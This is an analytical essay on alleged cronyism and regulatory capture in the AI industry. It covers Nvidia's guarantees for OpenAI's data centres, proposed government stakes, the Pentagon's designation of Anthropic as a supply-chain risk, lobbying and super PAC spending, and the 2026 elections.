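By 2026 the argument that the industry did not need a public guarantee had become stronger, because OpenAI's suppliers were providing private ones. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the arrangement in Ohio. Nvidia, which will supply the chips, is providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts. It has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears, up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site. Nvidia can judge the risk better than most officials could, and its shareholders will bear the loss if it is wrong.

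The data centres would also remain usable if a tenant went bankrupt. Epoch AI noted that when OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, Microsoft teamed up with the builder on an adjacent 900-megawatt site. That one replacement came during a boom, so it doesn't prove that buyers would appear in a crash, when prices would be much lower. But investors would bear the loss from a low price, and the new owner could still run the machines.

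The usual objection to bailouts applies here. A company that expects a rescue will borrow more and take larger risks, and lenders will watch it less carefully. But a promise not to rescue anyone is hard to believe if the failure would bring down banks and pension funds. Nvidia's guarantee could make this worse, since one tenant's failure would then hurt the company that supplies everyone else. If the government had to step in, it could protect the banking system, or keep essential computers running through bankruptcy, and still let OpenAI's shareholders lose their money. A rescue that spared the shareholders of one well-connected company, while others in the same position failed, would be close to a textbook case of cronyism.

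### Government stakes

Between June and October 2026, attention turned to whether the government should own part of the AI companies. OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 per cent stake. The idea also had support on the left, where Senator Bernie Sanders made his own proposal.

A donated stake is the reverse of a subsidy because it transfers value from a company's shareholders to the public. Donating 5 per cent of a hypothetical $1 trillion company, for example, would transfer $50 billion. The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, by contrast, involved public money from the beginning. In August 2025 the government took about a tenth of the company in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already been awarded.

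A gift of shares would create a conflict of interest, because the government would have a financial stake in a company that it regulates and buys from. If a safety rule reduced the value of the trillion-dollar company by a tenth, the government's shares would lose $5 billion. That is a small sum in the federal budget, but an official who manages the shares would notice it, and so would a president who boasts about their price.

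A defender of the idea could reply that the government already has such an interest, because it takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax. It does, but the tax applies to every company at the same rate. If OpenAI takes a contract from an equally profitable rival, tax revenue stays about the same, while a government that owns shares only in OpenAI gains. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove that bias, but the government would then gain by protecting the whole group from newcomers. Having an independent fund hold non-voting shares would make it harder for politicians to run the company, but the government would still gain just as much from favouring it.

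With a stake, the visible favour goes from the company to the state, so the first of the four questions becomes what the company gets in return. A gift worth $50 billion would be a bargain if it bought a guarantee, lighter regulation or priority for federal contracts worth $60 billion. A reported offer does not show that OpenAI asked for any of these, and the government need not accept it. The risk would be smaller if Congress set the terms by law for every company above a certain size, which would amount to a tax payable in shares. A disinterested official might well favour that as a way for the public to share in the profits from AI, but would be wary of a private bargain between one company and the White House.

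### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials who can reward friends can also punish companies that displease them, and a punished company's rivals may profit without having asked for anything. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Equal ceilings for four competitors do not look like favouritism. But a dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

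Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic a deadline, and the company did not give way. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage or spy on military systems. It also requires other defence contractors to keep the supplier's products out of their work for the Pentagon. Hegseth had also threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to provide Claude. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

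Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had made it under two laws. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

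The security argument is a serious one, because an army cannot depend on software whose maker might switch it off or alter it during an operation because it disapproves of the target. But every company that keeps control of its models has the same power, including OpenAI and Google. Anthropic differed from them because it had said openly which uses it would refuse. The government can call this evidence that Anthropic was more likely to use its power, while Anthropic can call it proof that the government punished it for stating its views. Both interpretations fit the facts, which helps explain why two courts sided with different parties in the same dispute.

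OpenAI gained from the dispute within hours of Hegseth's announcement, when Altman said that OpenAI had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. He said the agreement included limits on domestic mass surveillance and on the use of force without human responsibility. Those limits sound much like the terms Anthropic had wanted, but OpenAI's agreement allowed all lawful uses and tied the limits largely to existing law and policy, while Anthropic had wanted restrictions of its own. If the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's version, it had less need to label Anthropic a threat.

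There is little evidence that OpenAI caused the punishment. Altman publicly opposed the designation. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei blamed the quarrel partly on Anthropic's failure to donate to Trump or praise him, and he later apologised for the memo's tone. The memo is weak evidence because it gives an angry executive's guess about motives. The California ruling is stronger evidence because the court had heard both sides, but it concerned retaliation against Anthropic, not a favour to OpenAI.

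The answers to the four questions therefore differ between the Pentagon's choice of supplier and its designation of Anthropic. The Pentagon was entitled to buy from a supplier whose terms it preferred, and a disinterested official might have done so. The designation was a heavier penalty aimed at one company, and it could cost Anthropic business well beyond its $200 million contract. An official who only wanted reliable software could have let the contract lapse and bought from another company.

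## AI companies' lobbying and political spending

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent less than $500,000 on lobbying the federal government in 2023, and $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone. By then AI companies and their executives were also funding rival campaign groups, and some had given large sums to committees that support President Trump. Some of the companies were paying to defeat what others wanted, although critics often describe the spending as one industry buying policy.

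### Lobbying in Washington

Companies must report every quarter what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. These are the totals in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Most of the 2025 figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Axios (2025) gives OpenAI's starting figure, and Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives Anthropic's. Anthropic's later totals follow from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The last column comes from Stan's *OpenAI and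 Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Meta's 2023 total comes from OpenSecrets, which compiles the filings. Nvidia's 2023 total includes December 2022.

In the third quarter of 2026 Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million together, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. (Its totals run higher than those in the table, so the two sets should not be combined.)

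These sums are small for the companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, so $3 million a year is about 0.0003 per cent of either company's value. This fits Tullock's tentative view that democracies do not spend very much on rent-seeking. But spending may be low because lobbying is ineffective or because a little money buys a lot of influence, and the totals alone don't show which.

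Nvidia's dealings with the government look more like a bargain. The government had blocked Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, at an estimated cost of $50 billion in sales, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In 2025 Nvidia raised its lobbying budget nearly eightfold, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times. Trump relaxed the controls in July and again in December, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Anthropic wanted tight controls instead. Amodei has long argued for them, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls first among the subjects of the company's lobbying.

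### Europe, the states and preemption

In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI had sent European officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves "high-risk", the category with some of the Act's strictest duties. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not put all such systems in that category. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same result, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI contributed to the outcome. OpenAI said that officials had asked for the paper.

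Altman's positions in Washington and Brussels were consistent, and both suited OpenAI. He wanted future models to require licences and the products OpenAI was already selling to face lighter rules.

In the United States, the largest fight was over federal preemption of state laws. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to shield developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. The House then passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) calls preemption a dominant subject of that year's AI lobbying. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times* as too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

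In December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Raw Story that the order was "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants". Issue One also called the order a moratorium on AI regulation, which overstates its effect, because a president cannot repeal a state law. The order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and California's new law on frontier models still took effect the following month.

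The public-interest case for preemption, like the case against licensing, is that compliance is harder for small companies. Following fifty sets of state rules is a fixed cost, and a startup that sells nationwide has fewer lawyers than Meta to handle it. A single federal law replacing those rules would solve that problem. The ban proposed in 2025 included no federal rules to replace them, so it would mostly have removed regulation instead of making it uniform.

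California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. OpenAI had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with California's. Both companies welcomed New York's similar RAISE Act when its governor signed it that December, but also asked for a federal standard.

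### Sacks's accusation

The best-known charge against Anthropic came from David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, who wrote on X on 14 October 2025 that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about reasons to fear AI.

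Amodei replied a week later that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

The terms of the two state laws mostly support Amodei. SB 53 covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. The training run then takes

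10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

and costs about $140 million. Few startups can pay for that. Those that can still have to publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents, but the duty to publish a safety framework begins only when revenue passes $500 million. New York adopted the same revenue line. If full compliance cost $3 million a year, the smallest company subject to it would pay 0.6 per cent of its revenue.

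Sacks's complaint would be stronger against state laws that regulate how companies use AI. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk systems, for example, applied to much smaller businesses. But to blame Anthropic for such laws, he would have to show that it had pushed for them.

SB 53's thresholds do not exempt large rivals. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, says in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). But the law hinders large rivals very little, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had already published their own safety frameworks. A company with huge investments and almost no sales faces lighter requirements than any of them, a flaw that an established company would be unlikely to design into the law.

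According to Issue One, Sacks had sold some prominent holdings, but he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies that would benefit from blocking state laws. His investments and Anthropic's revenue give both sides a financial stake, but that does not make his accusation or Anthropic's safety concerns false.

### Super PACs and the president's committees

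A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The largest in AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in 2025. Meta-funded super PACs had $65 million by February 2026, according to Sludge (2026).

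Public First, a rival network, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, and Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's gifts may not be spent on elections. Even with that condition, the gifts can free the group to spend more of its other funds on elections.

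Donations to the president's own causes fit the idea of cronyism better than donations to super PACs that back candidates in both parties. In September 2025, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. Brockman has said they were supporting policies that help American innovation. Altman and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and several technology companies have pledged money for the new White House ballroom. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, calls the inaugural fundraising an "open invitation for corporate bribery". That describes the risk, but a bribe requires an exchange, and nobody has shown what any of these donors received in return.

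### The 2026 elections

The AI networks' biggest fight was the June primary for a Democratic House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat did not give Leading the Future a more sympathetic member of Congress. The spending against Bores may still deter legislators considering similar bills.

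The AI-funded political networks did badly in the November 2026 midterms. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost her Senate race in South Carolina and whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win Congress. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

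Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those Public First supported, so part of the result reflects a bad year for the party. Money also tends to follow expected winners, so a super PAC's record is a poor measure of its power. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races they were favoured to win but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Spending in safe seats does little to change who wins, but it can still earn the gratitude of the legislators who win them.

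The companies that oppose new rules have had more money than supporters of regulation, but supporters have had some too. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safety, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Public First's $15 million for Bores is a counterexample.

### What researchers can show about influence

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Interviews can uncover private methods that leave no public record, but they cannot establish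 how often those methods work, and experts who study the problem may be more worried about it than most people.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Abeba Birhane and colleagues used 100 news articles to build a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms of influence. Investigators can use it as a list of places to look, but it is little evidence of how common each mechanism is, because journalists write about suspicious lobbying far more than about meetings that changed nothing. A news report that a favourable law followed a company's request also can't show what the legislature would have done without the request.

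A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. The researchers collected public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed short comments and mass mailings, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. About four in five of the extracted citations were correct in a test against human readers.

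In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence overall than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory, at least for public comments. But Tran and colleagues did not measure how regulators used the comments, and their sample excludes private meetings, where a company might be more persuasive. Earlier studies they review did look at outcomes, with mixed results. Susan Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Love analyzed 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

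None of the three AI studies can show that lobbying caused a particular law. Showing this would require comparing similar bills that companies did and did not lobby on, for example, or drafts from before and after a meeting. The *Time* report on the EU Act comes closer because it matches a company's request with a later text, though other companies had made the same request.

Dean Ball defends the industry in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), arguing that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out rivals. Apart from Altman's licensing proposal, the record since 2023 mostly supports him. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have put far more effort into stopping state rules than into creating rules for others, and Anthropic has backed laws that exempt small companies. But Ball's argument addresses only the charge that companies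 want barriers to entry, not the charge that they weaken the rules that apply to themselves, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Wei's experts were more worried about corrosive capture.

Lobbyists also give lawmakers information they need. Few congressional offices employ anyone who has trained a large model, and a badly informed law could miss the danger or ban something harmless. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. This is a good argument for technical briefings, but it does not apply to spending $8.1 million on campaigning against a legislator or to donating money for a ballroom.

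### The voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" earlier that month. The companies reportedly helped to write it. That is unsurprising for a voluntary agreement, since a company will not sign terms it has had no chance to discuss, and technical promises written without engineers may be impossible to keep.

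The greater danger is that a voluntary promise replaces binding rules. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in the same month. If senators opposed the bills because the accord seemed to make them unnecessary, the companies gained a great deal from helping to write the accord. The timing alone does not show that this was the senators' reason, because many Republicans had opposed such bills for years.

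### The four questions applied

The four questions give very different results for the companies' requests. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and the RAISE Act is the weakest basis for a charge of cronyism. The laws give it no contract or exemption, they apply to every developer above the same threshold, and an official with no interest in the company could easily want large developers to publish their safety plans. Anthropic's endorsement may have helped SB 53 pass, but it is ordinary politics for a company to influence a reasonable rule.

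Federal preemption of state AI laws would be worth far more, and it would benefit every developer at once, which makes it a question of regulatory capture. The Brockmans' donation came three months before Trump's order against state laws, which is consistent with an exchange. But Trump had revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office, long before the donation. A disinterested official might also want one national standard, but would probably write it before abolishing the state laws.

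Permission to sell chips to China was a valuable favour to Nvidia, and Trump granted it after private meetings with Huang, the company's chief executive. But Trump also said that the government would take a quarter of the revenue, and he offered similar terms to other American chipmakers, including Nvidia's rival AMD. Officials who had never met Huang could also disagree about the policy. Some think that selling chips to China keeps its companies dependent on American technology, while others think that it strengthens a military rival. The decision to relax the controls is easier to defend than the way it was made, because a published rule with stated security criteria would have let Nvidia's competitors and Congress see why the president had changed his mind.
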